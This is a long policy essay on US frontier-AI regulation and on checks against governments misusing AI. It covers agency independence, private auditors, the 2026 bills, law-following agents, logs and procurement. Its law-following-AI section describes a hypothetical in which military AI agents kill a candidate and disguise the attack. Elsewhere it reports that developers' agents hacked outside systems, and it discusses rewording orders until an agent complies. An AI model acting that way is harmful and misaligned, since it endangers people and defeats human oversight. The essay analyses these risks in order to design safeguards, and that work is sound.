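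The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection for its governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". An agency founded in 2027 could hardly claim a long tradition. In *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, Bomboy (2026) calls the ruling narrow and says it concerned the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.

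From 1984, under the *Chevron* precedent, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. If Congress told an AI agency to regulate "dangerous models" and said no more, a judge would decide whether that included models that companies use internally. The agency's interpretation might persuade the judge, but the judge wouldn't have to accept it.

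Congress can solve much of this through careful drafting. It may still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and a court then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. The Supreme Court wants especially clear permission for powers of great economic or political importance, which would probably include a power to block frontier models. Judges still defer to agencies on technical facts. In a 1983 case about the NRC, the Supreme Court told them to be most deferential about predictions "at the frontiers of science".

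### What independence is left

The ruling in *Slaughter* lets Congress create bodies that work for Congress. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who accepted independent agencies that help Congress with its own work but wrote that Congress "may not foist those agencies upon the President". GAO already works for Congress, and its investigators got attack plans from four chatbots. A testing office in the legislative branch could examine models and publish its findings without the president's permission. It couldn't fine a company or block a release, because those are executive powers.

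Congress can also set rules for how an executive agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service lists quorums, supermajority requirements, and Senate approval of appointments. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, requiring four votes would let the other two members block a decision.

That veto would protect companies from justified penalties as well as political attacks. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes from six members to act, regularly deadlocks, and lost its quorum in 2025. Congress could require four votes only for unusual steps, such as an emergency order against a single company, and let a simple majority approve ordinary enforcement. A president could still dismiss members until the rest complied.

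State regulators are the most independent of the White House, since no president can dismiss a state official. But states have smaller budgets and governors who want the industry's jobs, and Congress can override their laws.

The obstacle to independence is partly specific to the United States. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent, and in 2014 the EU's top court ruled that Hungary had broken that law by ending its data commissioner's term early. The EU's AI Office lacks this protection because it is part of the Commission. European legislators could make it more independent by amending the AI Act, without having to overcome a ruling like *Slaughter*.

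### Three ways to borrow experts

Few governments can hire enough specialists, so several proposals would use private ones. Under the Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy plan, as Kornbluh describes it, the government would assign testers to check a developer's model. A plan sent to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, would have state-licensed auditors monitor the largest developers continuously.

The third approach is the regulatory market, which the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each developer must hire one and follow its rules. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short. Because the regulators compete, they have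 a reason to invent better and cheaper oversight, and they can pay experts market salaries.

The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes a similar case for licensing private verifiers instead of only giving the US centre more money. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Guaranteed demand would attract investment in the science of measuring models.

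| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who chooses the tester | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-assigned testers | The government | The government | Officials assign testers who are too friendly or too hostile |
| State-licensed auditors | The state | Depends on the final law | Auditors grow close to the company they watch every day |
| Regulatory markets | The government sets outcomes and private regulators choose methods | The developer | Developers hire the most lenient regulator |

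Regulatory markets work best where accidents are common enough to count, and are much weaker against catastrophes. If a regulator's clients go ten years without a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 26% a year, because a risk that high would produce ten years without one about 5% of the time. The government would have to judge private regulators on smaller incidents, which companies may not record. August audited a university's chatbot and found that it had opened students' personal records unnecessarily. The engineers had fixed the problem but made no official record of it, because no rule required one.

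### What happened with credit ratings

The closest precedent for compulsory private oversight is the credit-rating industry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US rules required or encouraged many banks and funds to hold investments with high ratings from recognised agencies such as Moody's. Banks that packaged home loans into securities paid the agencies to rate them, and could go to another agency if they expected a poor rating. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

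The payment system was only part of the problem. The rating agencies' models relied on data from years in which house prices mostly rose, and official rules guaranteed the agencies customers even when their ratings were poor. A regulatory market for AI would share these weaknesses. Its regulators would have a handful of very rich clients and a short history of data from weaker models.

After the crisis, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign the raters of such securities. The final law replaced this with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never adopted the idea. There is better evidence from India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid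 them a fixed fee from a common fund and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and their factories cut pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment alone achieved. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's hidden abilities. Still, the experiment gives good reason to prefer testers whom the developer neither picks nor pays directly. The government must also employ enough experts to repeat some of the tests. The FAA had too few experts when it relied on Boeing's staff to certify the 737 MAX.

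### The industry's own authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to set standards themselves through their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work in mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would write standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

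The companies took the idea from FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and it can fine or expel them. But the law requires most brokers to join, and the SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body can't use government power unsupervised. Even with that backing, FINRA failed to follow up credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud.

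The AI version would have weaker backing. According to Stan, citing The Information, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies haven't set out any enforcement powers, so a developer that disliked a decision could presumably leave.

The authority could still be useful. Common definitions would let governments compare one company's incidents with another's, and a later law could make its better standards compulsory. The same companies and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to advance safety research and share good practice, but it didn't prevent the break-ins of 2026. In a letter to the Senate published in September by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, a coalition asked for the government to set the standards and for audits to be compulsory and independent. The signatories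 include Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, so the demand has support well beyond AI specialists.

### The proposals of late 2026

| Proposal | Main powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside testing, civil penalties, emergency power to stop a model | Outline published on 19 November, bill text still to come |
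| Senator Mark Kelly's framework | Official hazard levels, federal examiners inside developers, liability for hiding risks | Published as a plan |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | A working off switch, and federal orders to use it in an emergency | Announced in July |
| California's report | State standards, continuous outside checks, shutdown orders, limits on self-improving AI | Recommendations published on 18 November |

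Two Democrats and a Republican are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further. Kornbluh adds that it would make developers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text.

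Kelly's *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would regulate AI like nuclear material and dangerous germs. Within six months, technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to models and facilities. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

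Examiners who work inside a company see problems early, but they can start to think like its staff. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim why it had missed the coming financial crisis, and Beim reported that its bank supervisors had become too deferential. Moving examiners between companies every few years would help prevent this. Kelly's six months is also very little time to agree on levels that testers can't yet measure reliably.

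A bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require the biggest developers to maintain a reliable way to turn off their strongest models, according to Kornbluh. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The government could also restrict a model without shutting it down, which would spare hospitals and other users who depend on it (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

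An emergency power would need strict limits, given how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. ICE is part of Homeland Security, so a company that refused to supply ICE might worry about the department holding that power. Congress could require written evidence of the danger, make each order expire within days unless a judge extended it, and forbid using the power in disputes over contract terms or in response to public criticism.

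After a September order by Newsom, a state agency wrote California's report with advice from four outside experts, including Hadfield. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the report's main recommendations. The state would set minimum standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to show they could shut a model down, and the state could order them to do so in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

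Parts of the plan already have a legal basis. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up certification for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The rest mostly needs new laws, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. California has unusual reach because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). A federal law that overrode state rules could still undo much of the plan.

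The federal proposals also face a deadline. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Build the capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build institutions, legal authority and sources of information now, before every argument about restrictions is settled, and decide on heavier rules later. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution might arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, that nobody knows yet how best to govern it, and that some regulation will eventually be necessary. Institutions also take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty will start too late.

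Winter and Bullock's list includes reporting duties, whistleblower protections, information sharing with allies, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. It also includes voluntary and compulsory testing before release, and voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but hardly burden companies.

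The idea fits the earlier example in which a strict rule passed now was worth 3.6 points and waiting was worth (1 − q) × 6 − 1, where q is the chance that the industry can block the rule later. If q is 40%, waiting is worth only 2.6 points. If Congress gives an agency the necessary powers now, the industry has less to block. Should that cut q to 15%, at a cost of 0.3 points, waiting is worth

(1 − 0.15) × 6 − 1 − 0.3 = 3.8

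which is slightly better than acting at once. The benefit disappears if the agency has the power but not the will to use it.

Winter and Bullock go too far when they argue that almost anything governments can do to improve the odds, even slightly, would be worth the cost. Besides the expense to taxpayers, there is a risk that a later government will abuse the powers it inherits. Congress can't easily take those powers back. In *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto a law that reduced an agency's power, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto.

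A sunset clause would help because the powers would expire unless Congress renewed them. Section 702 lapsed this way when too few legislators trusted the administration with it. But the industry could also wait for the powers to expire, so an expiry date makes more sense for emergency orders and intrusive access than for the basic duty to report accidents.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Obernolte–Trahan draft bill of June the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws. This objection suggests that Bullock cares a lot about keeping options open, since such a bill would give the country one regulator and remove the others that might act if that one failed.

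The events of 2026 also raise the question of when "later" begins. A duty to report break-ins is clearly part of building capacity. Leaving containment during tests to voluntary standards is harder to justify now that several companies' models have attacked outside systems.

### Capture and the largest firms

Critics of strong agencies predict that the biggest developers will end up controlling them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation and made very similar proposals. They may be sincere about the danger, or they may expect to write rules that suit them. Outsiders can learn more from the details of the proposals. OpenAI, for example, wants the government to test models without being able to block them, and wants federal law to override state law.

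Making capture visible and giving someone else the power to act on it is more useful than weakening the agency. A weaker agency wouldn't prevent another Davis-Besse, because the companies would then make the decisions themselves. If the agency has to publish its test results and its reasons for overruling its own experts, Congress, an attorney general or a rival company can challenge a bad decision.

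Compliance costs also favour large developers. If outside audits cost $5 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it, one with $500 million would spend 1%, and one with $50 million would spend 10%. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, scales its duties to a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

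Revenue doesn't reliably indicate danger, because a small company could train or copy a very capable model before it had many customers. A hazard scale like Kelly's would cover that company because it is based on what a model can do. The company would then face the same safeguards as large developers, and might not be able to afford them. Governments could fund its tests with a levy on the largest developers, which would keep the safety standard the same for everyone without leaving the market to established companies.

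## How could governments be stopped from misusing AI themselves?

A regulator that tests companies' models can't stop a president from ordering the government's own AI to break the law. Preventing that requires checks on the government itself. Engineers can build some of these checks into the AI, and purchasing officials can write others into contracts. The rest depend on legislators, judges, internal watchdogs and employees willing to speak up. The people responsible for a check can often remove it too, so it matters who they are.

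### AI that refuses illegal orders

Law-following AI agents are built to refuse to break the law, even when the person they work for orders it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should require this of agents in high-stakes government jobs. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

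Their most extreme example is set in 2032. A president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI hacking agents to kill the opposing candidate, an order that human officers might have refused or exposed. The agents find out that the candidate will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus, take control of the bus and steer it off the bridge. They also copy the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it.

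Fear of punishment restrains human officials, but an AI agent has no money to lose and can't go to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate what this means for victims with a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person, it deceived the staff who withheld the medicine, and the state itself may be immune.

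They therefore want the government to test agents before using them in such jobs, and to reject any that don't reliably follow the law. Congress could also let people sue the government for harm its agents do, and courts could cancel orders that came from a henchman. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a parallel for giving duties to something that isn't a legal person in Spain, where the law recognises entities without legal personality.

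It is less clear whether anyone can build such an agent. Current models can read statutes and look up cases, and several developers already instruct their agents to obey the law. But in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic still engaged in hacking, which is plainly illegal. A government could instead ban agents from sensitive jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of a broad ban, partly because officials may need trusted AI to supervise the companies' AI. For arrests and the use of force, though, a ban may be the better rule until tests of whether agents obey the law improve, because compliance with a ban is much easier to check.

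### An order to audit the opposition

Suppose the US tax agency uses AI agents to choose whom to audit, and a White House aide tells one of them to audit the ten largest donors to the other party. The agent finds section 7217 of the tax code, which makes it a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer. It finds that none of the exceptions applies and refuses. The same section requires tax agency employees to report such requests to an inspector general, and Congress could extend that duty to AI agents.

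The aide then tries a subtler approach and has a Treasury official order audits of every charity that funded groups whose protests turned violent. Most of these charities have criticized the president. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch normally treats as binding, approves the order. The charities say the order punishes political speech, and no court has ruled on it. The agent's response now depends on whose reading of the law it follows.

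| Whose reading the agent follows | What it does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department's | Starts the audits | The president's own lawyers can approve abuses |
| Its own | Depends on the model's reasoning | Every copy of the agent may act on the same odd legal theory |
| Its prediction of a court's ruling | Refuses if similar cases went against the government | Many disputes over executive power never reach a court |
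| The intention of whoever wrote its rules | Depends on the authors | The authors may have intentions that nobody else knows about |

O'Keefe and colleagues think the most intuitive option is for an AI agent to predict how a court would rule on an act. Federal judges already do something similar when a case depends on a question of state law that the state's highest court hasn't settled. But the agent would have to ignore anything that might change the ruling without making the act legal, such as a bribed judge, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon.

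Forethought warns against training agents to defer completely to any court or committee, because that body could then stage a coup itself. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, soldiers today would probably ignore it, but agents trained to obey the court would comply. Forethought's best alternative is to have agents predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith, though this is harder to define than complete deference.

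In a case like the charity audits, the AI agent could hold off, refer the dispute to a human official and a court, and go ahead only if they approved. This works for audits, which can wait a few months, but not for responding to an incoming missile. Letting one judge decide would also be risky, since a single ruling could change how every government AI agent in the country behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

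A president might challenge the arrangement in court. Presidents have authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and in *Slaughter* the Supreme Court held that those who use executive power must answer to the president. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the use of agents that reject a president's interpretation. The case for an agent refusing an order is much stronger when the law is clear. The Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution in 2024, but an order can be illegal even if the president cannot be prosecuted for giving it.

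### Who writes the agent's rules?

Training an agent to follow the law currently falls to its developer, whose engineers would decide which laws count, how sure the agent must be that an order is illegal before refusing it, and what it does in doubtful cases. Critics can reasonably object that this gives a private company a veto over elected officials, which is what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. A company that opposed deportations, for example, could train its agents to find a legal problem with every deportation order.

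O'Keefe and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that law is a more legitimate standard than a company's own ethics. Elected legislators write it, anyone can read it, and courts can settle disputes about it. Officials who suspect that an AI agent's refusal is biased can compare it with the statute. Congress could further reduce the developer's power by listing the laws that matter most and having someone other than the developer test whether agents follow them.

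A refusal also leaves officials free to act without the agent. An official who thinks the charity audits are legal can sign the order, start the work and answer for it later. The refusal only makes it harder to act without a named person taking responsibility. But this argument weakens as agencies lose the staff who could do the work by hand.

If the executive branch writes the rules instead, it can require AI agents to obey the president. The safest arrangement is probably for Congress to choose the laws, the developer to train the agent, and a body independent of both the company and the agency to test it. Even this may not last, because Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law as well as obey it. If the same model drafts and interprets a rule, the law no longer limits that model from outside.

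### Logs that outsiders can read

Even a well-trained agent will sometimes give in. Suppose it refuses an illegal order 99 times out of 100, and an official can reword the order as often as necessary. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 versions succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With five attempts, the chance is about 5%. Limiting attempts therefore helps a lot. Logging them does too, because 99 rejected versions of the same order are strong evidence of what the official wanted.

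Forethought recommends that reviewers look at logs that cover long periods and know each user's official duties, since misuse can look innocent in a single session. A request for a critic's travel records may have a good explanation, but probably not if it is one of thirty such requests about different critics.

An agency shouldn't hold the only copy of its AI systems' logs. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of its interrogations of two detainees, and prosecutors never charged anyone for it. An agency's systems could send each day's log to an inspector general and a congressional committee, along with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one entry. Forethought proposes using such fingerprints to detect tampering with a model's weights.

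Insiders can also learn from logs and standard checks which orders will pass, as Peterson's model of political turnover predicts. Peterson suggests limiting how many versions of an order an official can submit, separating the office that reviews an action from the one that carries it out, and reversing wrongful approvals quickly. Outside reviewers should therefore see the full log, but the official who gave the order should learn much less about why the agent refused.

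Reviewers can oversee an AI agent without matching its expertise. Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that judges have long supervised agencies with far more expertise than their own. They check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than excuses invented later. Courts could demand the same of an AI agent, although a model's written explanation doesn't always match what produced its answer.

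### What the government buys

Forethought wants armed forces to get AI from several independent developers, so that if one company's models have a secret loyalty, those models can't control everything. Hiring several contractors isn't enough if they all build on the same model.

The way an agency combines its suppliers matters as much as their number. If an official can take a rejected order to another model, the order goes through as soon as one model accepts it. The agency could instead require approval from two developers' models for sensitive actions, so that either model could block an order. If each model rejected 99% of illegal orders, as before, and their errors were independent, both would approve a given illegal order once in 10,000 attempts. An official with 100 attempts would then have about a 1% chance of success. The real protection would be weaker, because tricks that work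 on one model often work on others. Requiring two approvals would also block more lawful orders.

Forethought also wants developers to publish the rules they train their models to follow, with redactions for military systems, and to write limits on misuse into government contracts. Published terms let outsiders notice when a limit disappears. An agency can still avoid the limits by switching suppliers.

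Forethought also recommends barring government AI from serving partisan interests. The Hatch Act has imposed a similar rule on US federal employees since 1939. It forbids them to use their official authority to influence elections, although it exempts the president and vice president. In 2021 the office that investigates violations found that at least 13 senior officials in Trump's first administration had broken it. It was up to Trump to discipline them, and he did not. A ban on partisan AI would need an enforcer who doesn't work for the president.

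Current US purchasing rules address a different problem. A July 2025 executive order tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its buyers guidance on this in October 2026. A separate 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires agencies to avoid depending on one vendor and to control how vendors use government data. For high-impact uses, the budget office requires testing before deployment and human oversight, though agencies can waive these requirements.

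The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, has drafted its own AI clause. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) traces the clause to the budget office's memo. The March 2026 draft would have let the government use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting terms, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. This could have cancelled restrictions like Anthropic's across much of the civilian government. GSA pulled back from the "any lawful" use licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

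Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections to GSA's revised AI clause in August, including to its "unbiased AI principles" (Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause on 1 October without waiting for a formal rule (Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), effective 19 October (Robles (2026), *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

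The neutrality rules restrict what suppliers build into a model more than what officials do with it. A perfectly neutral model could still rank the president's critics by how easy they would be to prosecute. Neither the executive order nor the budget office's memos require a model to refuse illegal orders, and a later White House could rewrite all of them without Congress's approval.

### Experts who work for Congress

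Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The office had about 140 permanent staff and produced around 750 studies. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, which concluded that a perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to be a basis for policy. President Reagan was promoting such a defence, and the Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review the paper and stood by it.

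The president could not close the Office of Technology Assessment, but a new Republican majority in Congress did so in 1995 by ending its funding, which saved about $22 million a year. The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it again. The Government Accountability Office has done some of its work since 2019, and its chatbot tests are an example of what technical staff outside the executive branch can do. Britain's parliament has had a similar office since 1989.

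Rozenshtein recommends bringing the office back and giving judges technical training and their own expert advisers, but warns that Congress and the courts may understand AI well and still defer to the president. New legal powers would help more if they limited the president when Congress failed to act. For example, Rozenshtein suggests that Congress should have to authorise highly capable AI before the executive can use it, and that emergency declarations should expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed.

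A president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress needs a new law to end it against the president's wishes. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House couldn't reach the two-thirds majority needed to override him. If emergencies expired automatically, Trump would have needed Congress to vote to extend it. But a president can also veto a bill that introduces automatic expiry.

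### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general work inside US agencies, can demand the agencies' files, and report to Congress as well as to agency heads. An inspector general found that three homeland security agencies had broken privacy rules on phone location data. Rozenshtein proposes an inspector general for AI, with technical experts and access to classified systems.

A president can remove inspectors general quickly. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, without the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

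Inspectors general also depend on people who bring them information. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found the complaint credible and urgent, and thought the law required Congress to see it. The acting director of national intelligence held it back after the Office of Legal Counsel disagreed. The complaint got out because the inspector general told the congressional intelligence committees that it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following spring.

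Federal law protects most civil servants who report abuses or refuse to break the law, but that protection depends on enforcement, and the board that hears many of their appeals lacked enough members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. Protections for company employees have other gaps. California's SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic risk, but probably not an engineer who reports that a government customer is spying on citizens. A federal law protects contractors' employees who report violations, but it excludes work for intelligence agencies, where the worst surveillance abuses could occur.

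An agency that replaces its staff with AI will also have fewer potential whistleblowers. In their 2026 research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could report abuses to Congress by itself. Forethought similarly suggests that AI could report requests to help with a coup. Such a system would need careful limits, because a foreign spy could feed it fake evidence of a crime to make it reveal secrets. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest AI tools that help human whistleblowers report anonymously. These are less risky, but they still need a human who knows what happened.

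### The Church Committee and the secret court

US surveillance is a good test of oversight because Congress has tried both a public investigation and a secret court. The Senate set up the Church Committee in January 1975, after *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States. The committee found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies. The FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

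The committee had about 150 staff, could demand documents and published much of what it found. Its work led to permanent intelligence committees in both chambers and, in 1978, to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But the telegram programme had run for about 30 years before Congress discovered it, and the investigation began only because of a leak.

The permanent committees proved weaker after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President Bush let the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls without warrants, and officials told only a few members of Congress. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of those told, couldn't consult staff about the programme. In 2003 he wrote to the vice president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't properly evaluate it.

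The 1978 Act also created a secret court to approve surveillance in advance. From 1979 to 2012 it approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected 11, though judges often made the government change an application before approving it. In 2011 the court found part of the NSA's internet surveillance unconstitutional, and the agency changed it.

The court's worst failure was the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which it first approved in 2006. Its judges normally heard only from the government. In 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules since the programme began, but the court let it continue under tighter controls. The public learned of the programme from Edward Snowden in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it, and Congress ended it.

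The phone records programme also shows a weakness in law-following AI. Before 2013, an agent that predicted court rulings would have collected the records, because the only court to consider the question had approved. How well such an agent prevents misuse depends on the rulings it follows, and courts need to hear from both sides to rule well.

Congress responded in 2015 by letting outside lawyers argue before the secret court in important new cases and requiring the government to publish significant rulings where possible. These changes help the court decide legal questions more than they help it catch false facts. The court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. The inspector general could read the FBI's files, but the judges had to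 rely on what the FBI told them. A court that approved government uses of AI would need its own technical experts and an inspector with access to the AI systems' logs.

Judges also can't review a search they don't know about, and agencies avoid them altogether when they buy data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would make agencies get a court order to buy data that they would need an order to demand. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana adopted a similar rule for its own agencies in 2025. Because a warrant requires evidence against a particular target, requiring one would stop most bulk purchases of data for AI to search. Police would lose some leads in cases without a suspect, though an exception for emergencies would cover the most urgent cases.

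### Could a determined leader dismantle all of this?

Some of these safeguards would barely slow down a president.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it | What would slow them down |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing memos | The White House | Very little |
| Inspectors general | The president | A notice period |
| A supplier's terms of use | The agency, by changing supplier | Other suppliers with the same terms |
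| Logs | The agency, by switching them off | Reviewers who notice that the copies have stopped |
| A law requiring law-following AI | Congress and the president, or a president who ignores it | Lawsuits and published test results |
| Congress's technical office | Congress | A board split between the parties |

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks safeguards would still greatly reduce the risk of a leader seizing power. No leader can remove all of them alone if different people control them. Safeguards that have few drawbacks and a clear rationale are also harder to attack. And a leader who sees no obvious opportunity to seize power may never seriously consider it.

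Watergate supports the argument that officials can make an abuse of power politically damaging by refusing to take part. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out the order, and a third official dismissed the prosecutor. The public reaction forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned ten months later. The political damage came largely from officials refusing in public, which would not have happened if an obedient AI agent had sent the dismissal letter.

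Divided control is also weaker when one loyal party runs both Congress and the White House. If an AI agent designed to follow the law refuses a leader's orders, the leader may have it retrained or replaced, so the power to change a model needs at least as much protection as the power to give it orders. Forethought recommends requiring several people to approve such changes and keeping fingerprints of the approved model in several places, so that others can detect a secret replacement.

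Leaders will agree to these rules more readily if they don't know whom the rules will restrain, so Congress could delay when they take effect. A law that took effect in January 2029, when Trump's term ends, would bind a president nobody can yet name. The delay would leave two years without these rules, but both parties would have a reason to support the law.

Several legal and technical questions remain open. In their agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how far Congress can control government AI by attaching conditions to its purchase, and whether Congress should approve each system for each function. They also ask whether watchdogs can see enough of the executive branch while staying independent of a president who can fire them, and how anyone could be confident that a model has no hidden backdoor.

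The agenda also raises the possibility of government AI that obeys court orders automatically. Agents built this way might have prevented some of ICE's violations of court orders. But they would carry out a mistaken or forged order just as quickly, so they would need a way to confirm that an order is genuine and to pause while the government appeals.
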